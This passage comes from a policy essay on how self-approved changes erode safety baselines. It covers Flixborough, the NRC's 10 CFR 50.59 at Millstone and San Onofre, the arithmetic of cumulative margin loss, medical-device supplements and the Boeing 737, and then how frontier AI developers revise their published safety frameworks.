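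Nypro needed a reviewer, not necessarily from a regulator, who understood the forces on the pipe and had the authority to refuse the restart. The Court thought a qualified works engineer would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors first. An experienced engineer at a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, which part-owned Nypro, testified that he would have done the same if anyone had asked him. The company had told its staff that they could call him but had not required them to. A rule that firms must get an independent engineer's agreement to unusual changes would fill much of this gap without requiring regulator approval for every equipment change.

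Requiring official permission would not have been enough by itself either. The law already required licences to store some of the dangerous liquids at Flixborough. The local authority had licensed 8,500 gallons of naphtha and petrol, but the site held more than 430,000 gallons of flammable liquids. The unlicensed storage played no part in the explosion, but the Court called a licensing system that allowed it "clearly useless".

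## Millstone and San Onofre: checking self-approved changes afterwards

Unlike a chemical company, a reactor licensee has to send its regulator, the NRC, periodic reports on self-approved changes. If the licensee wrongly decided that a change didn't need NRC approval, the NRC has to discover the mistake from these reports, from its own inspections, or from someone inside the company.

### Reports and inspections

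The best figures on this work come from the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014). Licensees carry out about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor per year, or about 49,000 in total nationwide. They therefore settle about 99% of changes at the screening stage, and those changes never appear in their reports to the NRC.

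The NRC has not always read the reports on self-approved changes that it does receive. Its project managers, who handle each plant's licensing, are supposed to consider these reports when they review updates to the safety analysis report, and to finish each review within 90 days. The inspector general checked the reviews of 21 recent updates and found that five had met the deadline and nine had taken more than a year. Only two of the reviews mentioned the reports on self-approved changes. One project manager thought another group at headquarters looked at those reports, and a second thought regional inspectors used them.

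Inspection is the more serious check. Every three years, a regional team visits each plant to examine a sample of its changes. Under the 2008 version of the procedure, a team spent roughly 200 hours reviewing 6 to 12 evaluations, 12 to 25 changes that the licensee had screened out, and 5 to 15 permanent modifications. Resident inspectors, who work at the plant all year, can also follow a change while it is under way. But one NRC manager told the inquiry that inspectors can watch an activity every month for years before a different inspector finds something wrong with it.

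At San Onofre in California in 2009, the team read eight evaluations and 15 screened-out changes. If the plant's two working reactors made changes at the average rate, they had produced about 30 evaluations and 2,850 screenings since the previous visit. The inspectors therefore saw about a quarter of the evaluations but only about one screening in 190. Suppose that 1% of the screened-out changes should have gone further. The chance that a random sample of 15 would include at least one of them is:

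1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

NRC inspectors review the changes that look most important for safety instead of a random sample. This improves their chances of catching a serious mistake, but it means nobody can use their results to estimate how often licensees get the decision wrong.

Over 12 years, the NRC recorded 138 findings about licensees' use of 10 CFR 50.59, all of low safety significance. The former head of its reactor regulation office took this as evidence that the process works. A more senior official compared the small number of problems with the very large number of changes and wondered whether inspectors needed better training. The count is consistent with both explanations.

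### Millstone

When a reactor refuels, its used fuel goes into a pool of water, which must carry away the heat the fuel still gives off. The safety analysis report for Millstone Unit 1, in Connecticut, assumed a normal refuelling would put about a third of the core into the pool. For years the operator, Northeast Utilities, routinely moved the whole core, and often started sooner after shutdown than it should have. This saved time but put far more heat into the pool than the analysis of normal refuelling allowed for.

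George Galatis, an engineer at the company, objected to the practice in 1992 and eventually took his concerns to the NRC. In March 1996 *Time* magazine ran a cover story on him, reporting that NRC staff had known about the refuelling practice for years without stopping it. By the end of that month all three reactors at the site were shut. One restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but Unit 1 never did. In 1997 the NRC proposed a $2.1 million fine for violations at the site, the largest it had proposed until then, though the shutdown cost the company far more.

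The NRC had begun to question its own rules before the magazine story appeared. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, recounts that the discovery about Unit 1's refuelling led the agency's chairman to ask in late 1995 how licensees were using their freedom to make changes. The resulting review found that the NRC had not enforced updates to safety analysis reports, the baseline for assessing changes, in a way that ensured new analyses were included. If a licensee added a system and never described it in the report, later changes to that system might not be subject to the 50.59 test.

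Thompson also proposed that a licensee that discovers a mismatch between its plant and its report should correct it at the first suitable opportunity, such as the next shutdown that is long enough. If the licensee let that opportunity pass, the NRC would treat the mismatch as a change the licensee had chosen to make, and the licensee would have to evaluate it. A practice like Millstone's could then not become acceptable just by going on for a long time.

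The NRC's attention to the baseline lapsed again after Millstone. Over a later ten-year period, San Onofre's licensee submitted six updates to its safety analysis report, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General found records of only two reviews. Regional staff eventually noticed that the report left out many changes the licensee had made to its steam generators over 25 years.

### San Onofre's new steam generators

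The steam generators at San Onofre were heat exchangers about 65 feet tall. Hot water from the reactor flowed through thousands of thin tubes and boiled the water around them, while the tube walls kept the radioactive water separate from the steam. Southern California Edison expected its old generators to wear out before the reactors' licences expired in 2022, so it ordered four new ones from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. It estimated that the project would cost about $680 million.

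In June 2006, Edison told the NRC that it planned to install the new generators under 10 CFR 50.59. They were as tall as the old ones, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and weighed about 24 tons more. Edison applied for licence amendments only where the technical specifications had to change, such as those for inspecting and repairing the tubes. After screening the other changes, it fully evaluated three, all to methods of calculation. One was the use of the computer program ABAQUS instead of ANSYS to calculate stresses. Edison concluded that none of the three needed NRC approval.

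The NRC's 2009 team included this package in its sample. Two of the three inspectors had qualified about 14 months earlier, and the third was still in training. The inspector mainly responsible for the package said he had gone into the work right out of college, and this was roughly his second inspection of this kind. He remembered spending two or three days on the package. The team reported no problems, and installation began that September.

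On 31 January 2012, about a year after Unit 3 received its new generators, one tube began to leak and operators shut the reactor down. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) estimates that the leak exposed members of the public to at most 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. But more than 100 tubes had been rubbing against each other, and eight later failed pressure tests. Steam conditions inside the generators were harsher than the designers had predicted and made the tubes vibrate. *San Onofre Report Faults Oversight by Regulators* (Lee, 2014) reported that investigators traced the design error to Mitsubishi's computer codes and that the NRC cited Edison for failing to check the design properly.

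Edison asked to run Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days before inspecting its tubes again. In June 2013, while the NRC was still considering the request, the company announced it would close both reactors permanently.

### Did Edison need an amendment?

Members of Congress and campaign groups asked how a licensee could replace such large components on its own authority. The NRC Office of the Inspector General interviewed 30 NRC employees and four people from Edison, and found "no assurance" that the 2009 team had been right to accept Edison's decision. Edison's safety analysis report contained at least 14 changes of method that its screening had not mentioned. When the inspector general asked about these in 2014, NRC managers said they had too little information to tell whether Edison should have listed them. They also pointed out that the rule does not require licensees to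 document their screenings.

NRC staff disagreed about ABAQUS as well. The exemption for methods the NRC has already approved covers only the "intended application". Inspectors who followed up after the leak nevertheless accepted ABAQUS because other plants had used it in "similar applications". Two NRC branch chiefs who later read the file thought the inspectors should not have closed the question. The regional office defended its decision by citing a Texas plant where the NRC had accepted ABAQUS for analysing pipes.

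The NRC recorded only a minor violation, for an inadequate written evaluation. In 2015 Dapas and colleagues maintained that Edison's conclusion was consistent with the rule. Their opinion was not independent, because Dapas headed the regional office whose inspections the inspector general had criticised.

The dispute over ABAQUS also had little to do with the failure, because the serious error was in the model of how steam and water flowed through the generators. San Onofre's safety analysis report did not describe the method used to model this flow for the original generators, so an NRC inspector reasoned that Edison had no described method to depart from. Because of the gap in the baseline that the NRC had identified after Millstone, the criterion on methods did not cover the most important calculation.

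### Would a prior review have found the error?

Elmo Collins, who headed the NRC's regional office when Edison installed the generators, thought a prior review would probably have stopped them. He told the inquiry that the design was "basically unlicensable". Reviewers of an amendment would have worked through the NRC's Standard Review Plan, and Collins expected them to question how much steam the design allowed, which was up to 95% of the volume of the steam and water mixture. No other plant exceeded 90%. The question would have been relevant because the wear was later linked to dry, fast-moving steam.

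Other managers doubted that a review would catch a licensee's error. *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes* (2014), a blog's collection of passages from the inquiry, includes the view of the deputy regional administrator at the time. In his experience, if a licensee explains its model and reports the result, the NRC may simply accept the result. He did not expect a review to find a mistake in the model or its input data.

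Collins's argument requires only that an unusual figure would have made the reviewers ask for more evidence, not that they would have found the faulty code themselves. But Edison and Mitsubishi might well have answered with further results from the same flawed model. Exposing the error would probably have required someone to model the flow independently. An NRC specialist did so in 2012 and found discrepancies, but by then the worn tubes had given him a strong reason to look.

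A prior review would also have depended on what Edison disclosed. KPBS, a public broadcaster in San Diego, reported in January 2016 that letters, emails and minutes showed Edison had known of potential problems with the design. The company acknowledged that it had not raised the matter when it met the NRC in 2006. An NRC branch chief told the inquiry, however, that Edison appeared not to have known the computer code was wrong. Still, reviewers who heard about the earlier concerns would have had a much better idea of where to look. An amendment request would also have required public notice and given outsiders a chance to ask for a hearing, where their own experts could have challenged the design.

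A review before installation would therefore probably have raised the right question, but it is much less certain that reviewers would have answered it correctly. NRC officials took some comfort from the record at other plants. Since 1989, 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under 10 CFR 50.59 and six had done so after a license amendment, and officials knew of no comparable trouble before San Onofre. This suggests that licensees usually buy sound generators, but it does not show how well either process would catch a faulty one.

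### Making later checks work

The NRC could not settle the question of the 14 methods partly because it had no record of why Edison had left them out. Industry guidance advises licensees to document why they screened a change out, and many keep their reasons with the other paperwork for the change. Requiring this record by law would therefore add little work and would let inspectors check the decisions they now have most trouble reconstructing.

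Records are useful only to people who can get them and have the time and knowledge to judge them. At San Onofre, inspectors could ask for calculations and question the engineers, but one of the branch chiefs who read the file thought the standard inspection allowed too few hours for a package of that size. A separate NRC inspection of steam generator replacements allowed 350 hours, of which only about 60 were for the design. In 2015 the NRC decided to give inspectors more training but no general increase in hours, because more hours would have required a larger budget or fewer other inspections.

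Employees can notice problems that a small sample misses. Galatis worked with the people who were moving the fuel, so he didn't have to rely on happening to pick the right documents. NRC rules forbid licensees to punish staff for raising safety concerns, which makes it less risky for someone like him to come forward. But this protection achieves little if the regulator already knows about the problem and does nothing.

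The regulator also needs a way to undo a change that should not have gone ahead. Under the approach Thompson described, a plant already running with an unapproved condition could normally continue if its equipment still worked and the licensee applied for an amendment within days. Once shut down, the plant could not restart until the licensee corrected the condition or the NRC approved it. This approach suits a practice like Millstone's, which the operator can correct by moving less fuel or waiting longer before moving it.

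The change at San Onofre would have been much harder to reverse. Workers had to open the containment building to replace the generators, so undoing the replacement after the leak was impractical. Even the 2009 inspection came only weeks before installation began. One branch chief thought Edison might still have had time to supply the missing documents. But if the NRC had found the design itself unacceptable, Edison would have had to keep running on worn generators while it ordered new ones. The main loss at San Onofre was financial. Where the first sign of a mistake could be a large release of radioactivity, an inspection afterwards can help prevent the next accident but cannot protect the people already exposed.

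Collins suggested requiring an amendment for any major component of the reactor's cooling system. The NRC kept the existing rule, but Dapas and colleagues reported that it was updating its inspection procedures to flag major modifications that experts might need to examine before the plant operates with them. This is a reasonable compromise, because it uses scarce specialists on the few changes hardest to undo. But it would work best if the experts looked at the design before the licensee ordered the equipment. At San Onofre, Mitsubishi had held the contract for almost five years when inspectors began their review.

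## How small permitted changes add up

Replacing San Onofre's steam generators was one large change, which an inspector could find in the files and question. A plant can also move far from what its regulator approved through many small changes, and inspectors who check these one at a time will find no mistake, because the licensee classified each one correctly.

A test applied to each change limits the size of that change but not the total of all changes. If every accepted change also updates the baseline, as under 10 CFR 50.59, the test measures only the latest change. The baseline has to be updated because engineers must judge a new pump against the plant as it now is. According to the NRC's 1999 notice, this applies even to research reactors, which don't have to submit updated safety reports.

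### Ten per cent at a time

The reactor rule for radiation doses lets a licensee use up to 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If it uses the full allowance every time, the share of the original gap left after n changes is:

share left = 0.9ⁿ

After seven changes, the licensee has used more than half of the gap. After ten, it has used about 65% without asking the NRC. Some commenters on the 1999 rule wanted a 20% allowance, which would have let a licensee use 89% of the gap in ten changes.

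The table starts from one of the NRC's examples, a fuel handling accident with a calculated dose of 25 rem and a limit of 300 rem. The third column adds the cap of 75 rem from the NRC's Standard Review Plan. The last column shows a hypothetical alternative, in which all changes together may use only 10% of the original gap between the calculated dose and the limit.

| Changes made | Dose with the 10% rule alone (rem) | Dose with the review plan cap (rem) | Dose with a fixed limit on total change (rem) |
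|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 77.3 | 75 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 137.6 | 75 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 204.1 | 75 | 52.5 |
| 20 | 266.6 | 75 | 52.5 |

With the 10% rule alone, the dose after ten changes is about eight times the original. The permitted steps shrink as the dose rises, from 27.5 rem for the first change to 10.7 rem for the tenth, so the dose never quite reaches the 300 rem limit, but the margin below the limit shrinks with each change.

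This is a worst case, since many real changes leave the dose unchanged or reduce it. A moving baseline can even be stricter than a fixed one. Suppose a licensee voluntarily cuts a dose from 50 rem to 20, and a later change would bring it back to 50. The allowance is now 10% of 280, or 28 rem, so the 30 rem increase needs approval even though it only restores the original dose. Some commenters on the proposed rule complained about this effect, which gives licensees some reason not to record improvements they might later want to reverse.

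### Which limits stop the slide

In the table, the review plan cap is the main limit on the calculated dose, because it stays the same however many changes the licensee makes. But the NRC has not set such a cap for every accident. Without one, the only fixed limit on the calculated dose is the regulatory limit.

The design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material are also fixed, and a licensee may not exceed them even slightly without approval. The engineering codes to which it has committed are fixed too, and technical specifications stay in force until the NRC amends them. Without the control on methods, a licensee that had used up its margin could recreate it on paper with a more favourable calculation.

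These limits still allow considerable change. In one of the NRC's examples, a cooling system delivers 300 gallons a minute to a heat exchanger and 100 to the seals of the reactor's main pumps. New seals need 25 gallons more, so the licensee reduces the heat exchanger's share to 275. Its analysis shows that the heat exchanger can still do its job, and the change needs no approval. A later project could divert another 25 gallons if analysis again showed that the heat exchanger could do its job. Each diversion would be acceptable, but the plant would have less in reserve if the analysis turned out to be wrong.

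The combined effect of small changes is hardest to control when the test for allowing each one isn't numerical. *Final Rule* (Travers, 1999), a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners, reported that the commissioners had asked for a clearer definition of a "minimal" increase in accident frequency or equipment failures. The staff met with the Nuclear Energy Institute to look for one, but the institute could offer nothing more definite than its existing guidance. If engineers judge twenty changes to be minimal without estimating the increase from any of them, nobody can calculate the total increase.

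### The question the advisory committee asked

In February 1999 the commissioners asked their expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, for questions that would help settle the new rule. The committee's *List of Questions to be Addressed for Possible Resolution of Key Issues* (1999) includes "Should licensees be allowed to incrementally approach the limits?" The committee also asked whether it was enough for accumulated changes to stay within the limits, or whether some distance should remain between the best estimate and the limit.

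The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that many of the looser definitions of safety margin then under discussion would make tracking cumulative effects much more important. Licensees might have to update their safety reports more often and keep far more rigorous records. The committee was not sure that this would be less work than following a stricter rule.

Graham Wallis, the member who objected to the word "minimal", argued in the May letter that repeated 10% reductions would eventually leave effectively no margin. He suggested that the NRC say openly that the rule let licensees approach the limits at a manageable rate. He wrote that this might be the right policy, but that it was different from minimal change.

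Wallis also cited an industry proposal to treat an increase of up to 10% in an accident's estimated frequency as minimal. This sounds like the dose rule, but it behaves differently when repeated. The allowance is a share of the current frequency, not of the distance to a limit, so the permitted steps grow:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

Ten such changes would make the accident 2.6 times as frequent, and the formula itself would never stop the increase.

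In 1998, the NRC proposed requiring licensees to describe how each change affected the probability and consequences of accidents, so that its staff could track the cumulative effect. Many commenters called this burdensome, and some expected to have to quantify increases they had judged only qualitatively. The NRC dropped the requirement from the final rule, published in October 1999, because it considered the burden unwarranted given the specific criteria it had adopted and licensees' existing duty to update their safety reports.

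This answer is reasonable for doses that the review plan caps. It is less convincing for equipment reliability, because the criteria set no comparable limit and an updated report describes the plant as it is now without showing how much it has changed.

Small changes can add up even when a regulator must approve them in advance. *ACRS Meeting with the NRC Commissioners* (2000), a set of slides from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards for an October 2000 meeting, listed four developments at US plants: fuel that stays in the reactor longer, higher power, more realistic safety calculations, and longer plant lives. The committee planned to examine whether these were drawing on the same safety margins. The NRC reviews increases in licensed power before they happen, but a reviewer who looks only at the power increase may not see how much of the margin has already been used by keeping fuel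 in the reactor longer.

### Adding up risk under Regulatory Guide 1.174

The committee hoped that estimates of overall risk would eventually provide a better test. In a letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it argued that the traditional licensing approach was a poor basis for defining minimal change, and it preferred curves relating accident frequency to consequences. Powers, its chairman, wrote in March 1999 that attention should soon turn to a risk-informed version of 10 CFR 50.59.

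The NRC already had a method of this kind for changes that needed its approval. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, the NRC judges a change partly by how much it adds to the plant's core damage frequency. An increase below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year counts as very small. For an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the licensee must reasonably show that the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴. The NRC does not normally consider increases above 10⁻⁵. The limits for large early releases of radioactivity are ten times lower. The guide also requires adequate safety margins, layers of protection, and monitoring after the change.

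A limit on each increase has the same weakness as the dose formula. Suppose a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Fifty changes, each adding 10⁻⁶, would double it:

5 × 10⁻⁵ + 50 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁴

For very small increases, the guide does not generally require the licensee to calculate total risk unless there are signs that it is well above 10⁻⁴. It therefore asks licensees to consider each application in light of earlier ones. Ideally, the risk model already includes the earlier changes, so its total reflects their combined effect. The guide also encourages licensees to track changes in risk, including those they cannot quantify, and to use their models to find reductions as well as to justify increases.

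Assessing the changes together in a risk model is much better than making twenty separate judgements, because the model can show that two changes weaken protection against the same accident. But the result depends on what the model includes. A licensee may also improve the model between applications, and if the new version gives a lower risk figure for the same plant, that drop can hide a real increase in risk from the changes. To separate the two effects, somebody has to use the same version to model the plant before and after the changes.

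### Implants, hips and airliners

Medical devices provide some of the best counts of accumulated changes. *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) examined pacemakers, defibrillators and similar implants that the FDA approved between 1979 and 2012. It found 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements, which makers file to change an approved device. The median original application had 50 supplements. Excluding manufacturing changes that did not alter the design, makers obtained about 2.6 supplements per original application each year, which would come to 52 over twenty years.

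The FDA approved these changes usually without new clinical trials. Among supplements approved from 2010 to 2012 through a route mainly for significant design changes, the researchers found new human data on safety and effectiveness in only 23%. The FDA had earlier used the supplement system to approve Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, without a human trial. Medtronic withdrew it in 2007 because the wires were prone to fracture.

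By these counts, a doctor who relied on the original clinical trial might be relying on evidence about a version of the device from dozens of changes earlier. The counts don't measure how much each implant differed from the original, or how many changes did harm. Many supplements made devices smaller or extended their battery life, and laboratory tests can be adequate for such changes.

In the 510(k) system, a chain of comparisons can run through products from different makers, because a device's predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. Each device may be substantially equivalent to its predicate, yet the latest may differ a great deal from the first.

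Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced the predicates of the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010 after unusually many patients needed another operation. The ancestry shows that a maker could bring a device to market through a long series of comparisons, without a clinical trial of the final combination. It does not prove that accumulated differences caused the failures, since metal rubbing on metal was a known concern in some of the ancestors.

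Boeing's 737 is the best-known case in aviation. Regulators approved later generations in 1984, 1997 and 2017 as changes to the original 1967 certificate. The 737-100 was about 94 feet long, while the MAX 9 is about 138 feet long and can take off at roughly 75% more weight. Boeing had to apply newer rules to many of the areas it changed, but none of these approvals required the whole aircraft to meet the current rules at once. When Boeing added the MCAS flight-control software to the MAX, the design already contained decades of accepted exceptions.

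### Why the changes lean the same way

The 10% calculation assumes that every change uses up margin. If changes were as likely to add margin as to remove it, they would tend to cancel out. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why changes often don't offset one another. He described people at work as constantly trying small variations in how they do things. Managers push them to cut costs, and they look for ways to save effort. Over time, these pressures move the organisation towards the boundary of safe performance.

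The boundary is hard to see, especially in a well-protected plant. If there are three barriers against an accident, weakening one may have no visible effect, so the people who weakened it get no warning. Different departments may be weakening different barriers without knowing what the others are doing. Rasmussen thought that accidents such as Flixborough and Bhopal resulted from this kind of migration, not from a coincidence of independent errors.

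His model predicts the direction of change but not its speed, and it explains past accidents more easily than it predicts new ones. Regulators, insurers and safety staff also resist that change, sometimes successfully. Still, the model gives good reason to doubt that accumulated changes will average out when nearly all the proposals come from people trying to save time or money.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why the people involved do not notice small changes adding up. She studied the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The original design did not allow for hot gas eroding these seals. After a flight in 1981, engineers found erosion on one of them, analysed it, concluded that the seal could survive considerably more, and accepted the risk. When engineers found worse damage after later flights,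 they analysed that too and widened the range they considered acceptable. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and all seven people aboard Challenger died.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed the seals were safe enough. Other accounts put more weight on schedule pressure and on the managers who overruled engineers' objections the night before the launch. These explanations are compatible, because objections are easier to overrule when an organisation has already accepted a problem many times.

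Her account shows that people's sense of the baseline can shift while the document stays the same, a weakness the arithmetic does not capture. The original design still did not allow for erosion, but by 1985 the engineers were comparing each damaged seal with the last one. Keeping an old version on file will not help much if the people who consult it no longer take it seriously.

### Four remedies and their costs

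The most direct remedy is to keep a fixed reference version. The licensee compares each proposal with the current baseline to see what the new step changes, and with an earlier approved version to see how much has changed in total. This doesn't require a common unit of risk. Two people can read an old emergency plan beside a new one and see that the new one has three fewer posts, even if they can't calculate how much each post reduced risk.

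The reference becomes harder to work with as it ages. Engineers must keep the old documents usable, and more proposals will exceed the permitted distance from it because of earlier changes that everyone agrees were improvements. Somebody must therefore decide when to reset the reference. A firm that can do this alone could restart the count whenever it nears the limit, so a reset should require the same approval as the original version.

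A running total is more precise where changes affect the same measurable quantity, such as an aircraft's weight or the frequency of core damage. It can trigger a review after several small increases that would each have passed alone. Its main drawback is the measurement it requires, which licensees objected to in the NRC's 1998 proposal. Addition can also mislead when changes interact. Two changes that each disable one of two backups may look small separately, but together they leave no backup. And if the total lets improvements cancel increases, a firm can trade a well-understood protection for a benefit whose estimate is doubtful.

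Periodic full re-examination deals best with interactions between changes and with habits that insiders no longer notice. Many countries, including France and the United Kingdom, require reactor operators to review the whole plant about every ten years, partly by comparing it with modern standards. The United States has no equivalent requirement for power reactors. US operators must apply for renewal to run a plant beyond its original 40-year licence, but that review concentrates on ageing.

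A full review takes a lot of skilled labour, much of which goes into confirming that nothing has gone wrong. Problems can also accumulate for years between reviews. The reviewers need to be people who did not approve the earlier changes, or they may accept their own reasoning again.

Expiry puts the burden on the firm, because an approval lapses unless someone renews it. This works well for temporary repairs, where the usual problem is that people forget them. For a whole plant or product, expiry can remove something useful just because the paperwork is late, and the regulator will feel more pressure to renew as the deadline approaches. Age is also a crude measure of risk. In 2018 the FDA reported that nearly a fifth of 510(k) clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, and it considered steering makers towards newer ones. But a ten-year-old device with a good record may be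 a better predicate than last year's model, which has had little time to fail.

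## How frontier AI safety frameworks are changed today

A company that publishes an AI safety framework can change or replace it at any time, and it decides for itself how important each change is. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules requiring large developers to disclose and explain some revisions, but none of these rules requires outside approval before a revision takes effect.

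### Who approves a revision

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can object but has no veto. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to the framework's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

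Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews a proposed revision and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. That person also appoints the group's members and may decide without the group's participation. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. The company promises to review the framework at least once a year, but the review does not have to produce a new version, and the framework sets no deadline for publishing a change.

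In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind committed to revisiting the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate.

These rules set when a company reviews its framework and, at Anthropic and OpenAI, who decides on changes. Unlike the eight reactor criteria, they do not sort revisions by their effect. Anthropic and OpenAI can use the same internal process to clarify a definition or to withdraw a central promise.

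### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The Act does not define "material modification", so the developer makes the first judgement, much as a US aircraft manufacturer decides whether a design change is "appreciable". But the developer has far less guidance than the manufacturer, and no duty to record why it considered a change immaterial. The attorney general would have to show that a revision was material before penalising a developer for failing to explain it. The Act also sets no standard for the justification, so a developer that openly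 said it was dropping a safeguard because the safeguard cost too much would have met the requirement to give one.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Its main duties are scheduled to begin in January 2027, so the state cannot yet enforce them.

In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show how they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories assess their frameworks at least once a year and keep a changelog of how and why they have changed them. They must also give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, access to each update within five business days. This is closer to the reports that reactor licensees send the NRC, because a regulator receives the text directly and can ask questions about it. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of these models only since August 2026.

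### Anthropic's version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. The original policy specified the first sets of safeguards in detail but left those for more capable models largely open, because the company hoped to define them as it learned more.

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite was that capability levels had proved much harder to measure than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Another reason was that governments had acted slowly and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

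The third reason was that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND considered its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible", and said that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later safeguards loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

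Dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. However, uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a poor reason to promise less. Anthropic's own practice in unclear cases had been to apply the stricter safeguards anyway, as a cautious engineer would if an accident calculation had a wide margin of error.

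The difficulty of acting alone is a better argument, but it fits poorly with the purpose of the old policy. Anthropic had committed in advance to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The case for withdrawing that promise therefore has to rest on competitors. If Anthropic stopped and less careful developers carried on, the world might be no safer, and the company would have lost its influence over how others behave. That may be correct, but it was foreseeable in 2023, and outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise that holds only until keeping it becomes difficult.

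The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they might cause harm and how well its safeguards work. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report with little or nothing redacted, though none of the company's models required such a review in February. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals. It says that "rather than being hard commitments", these are public goals that it will grade itself on. By April it had met two of them. One was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, and the company replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. Updating goals in this way is sensible for managing research, but launching a project is easier than reducing a risk, and the company sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them.

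Anthropic explained the change openly and made it before its models reached the levels where the old promise would have been hardest to keep. That is better than quietly breaking a promise when it falls due, but the revision is still hard to check. In its version history, Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but not for version 3.0, which it calls "a comprehensive rewrite". Readers who want to know what happened to a particular promise have to compare the two documents by hand. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that leaves the decision to the company.

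### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025. The most disputed addition allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

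To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes in the wider field.

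The clause is similar in form to a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. But a device maker has to meet numerical limits that the FDA has accepted, whereas OpenAI decides for itself whether an increase in risk is meaningful. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival offers little protection if the rival has almost none. OpenAI could also use the clause without revising the framework, so the change would appear in an announcement but not in the version history.

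The clause could also work badly if several companies adopted it. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model with few protections, and two others each lower their safeguards to a level somewhat above the first developer's. Each might correctly judge that its own change added little to the existing risk, but the two changes together could add a lot. The conditions require each company to look at the overall risk, but neither would necessarily know what the other was about to do.

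The same revision changed when OpenAI could release a model. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Under the new text, it may release a model with "High" capability if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The two rules measure different things, so the change may not be as large a relaxation as it sounds. OpenAI had been rerunning its capability tests on models with the safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. It now rates the capability first and assesses the safeguards separately. The new method may well be better, but it makes it very hard to tell whether a given model would have passed under the old rule. This difficulty is why a reactor licensee usually needs approval to change the method it uses to judge safety.

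OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. It argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and that they did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It said it would continue to address them through its usage policies and misuse investigations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to many forms of persuasion but did not think this relieved OpenAI of its own responsibility. He pointed to the most serious level in the framework's first version, a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Such a model could plausibly cause severe harm, so his objection is strong, even if that model was a distant prospect in 2025.

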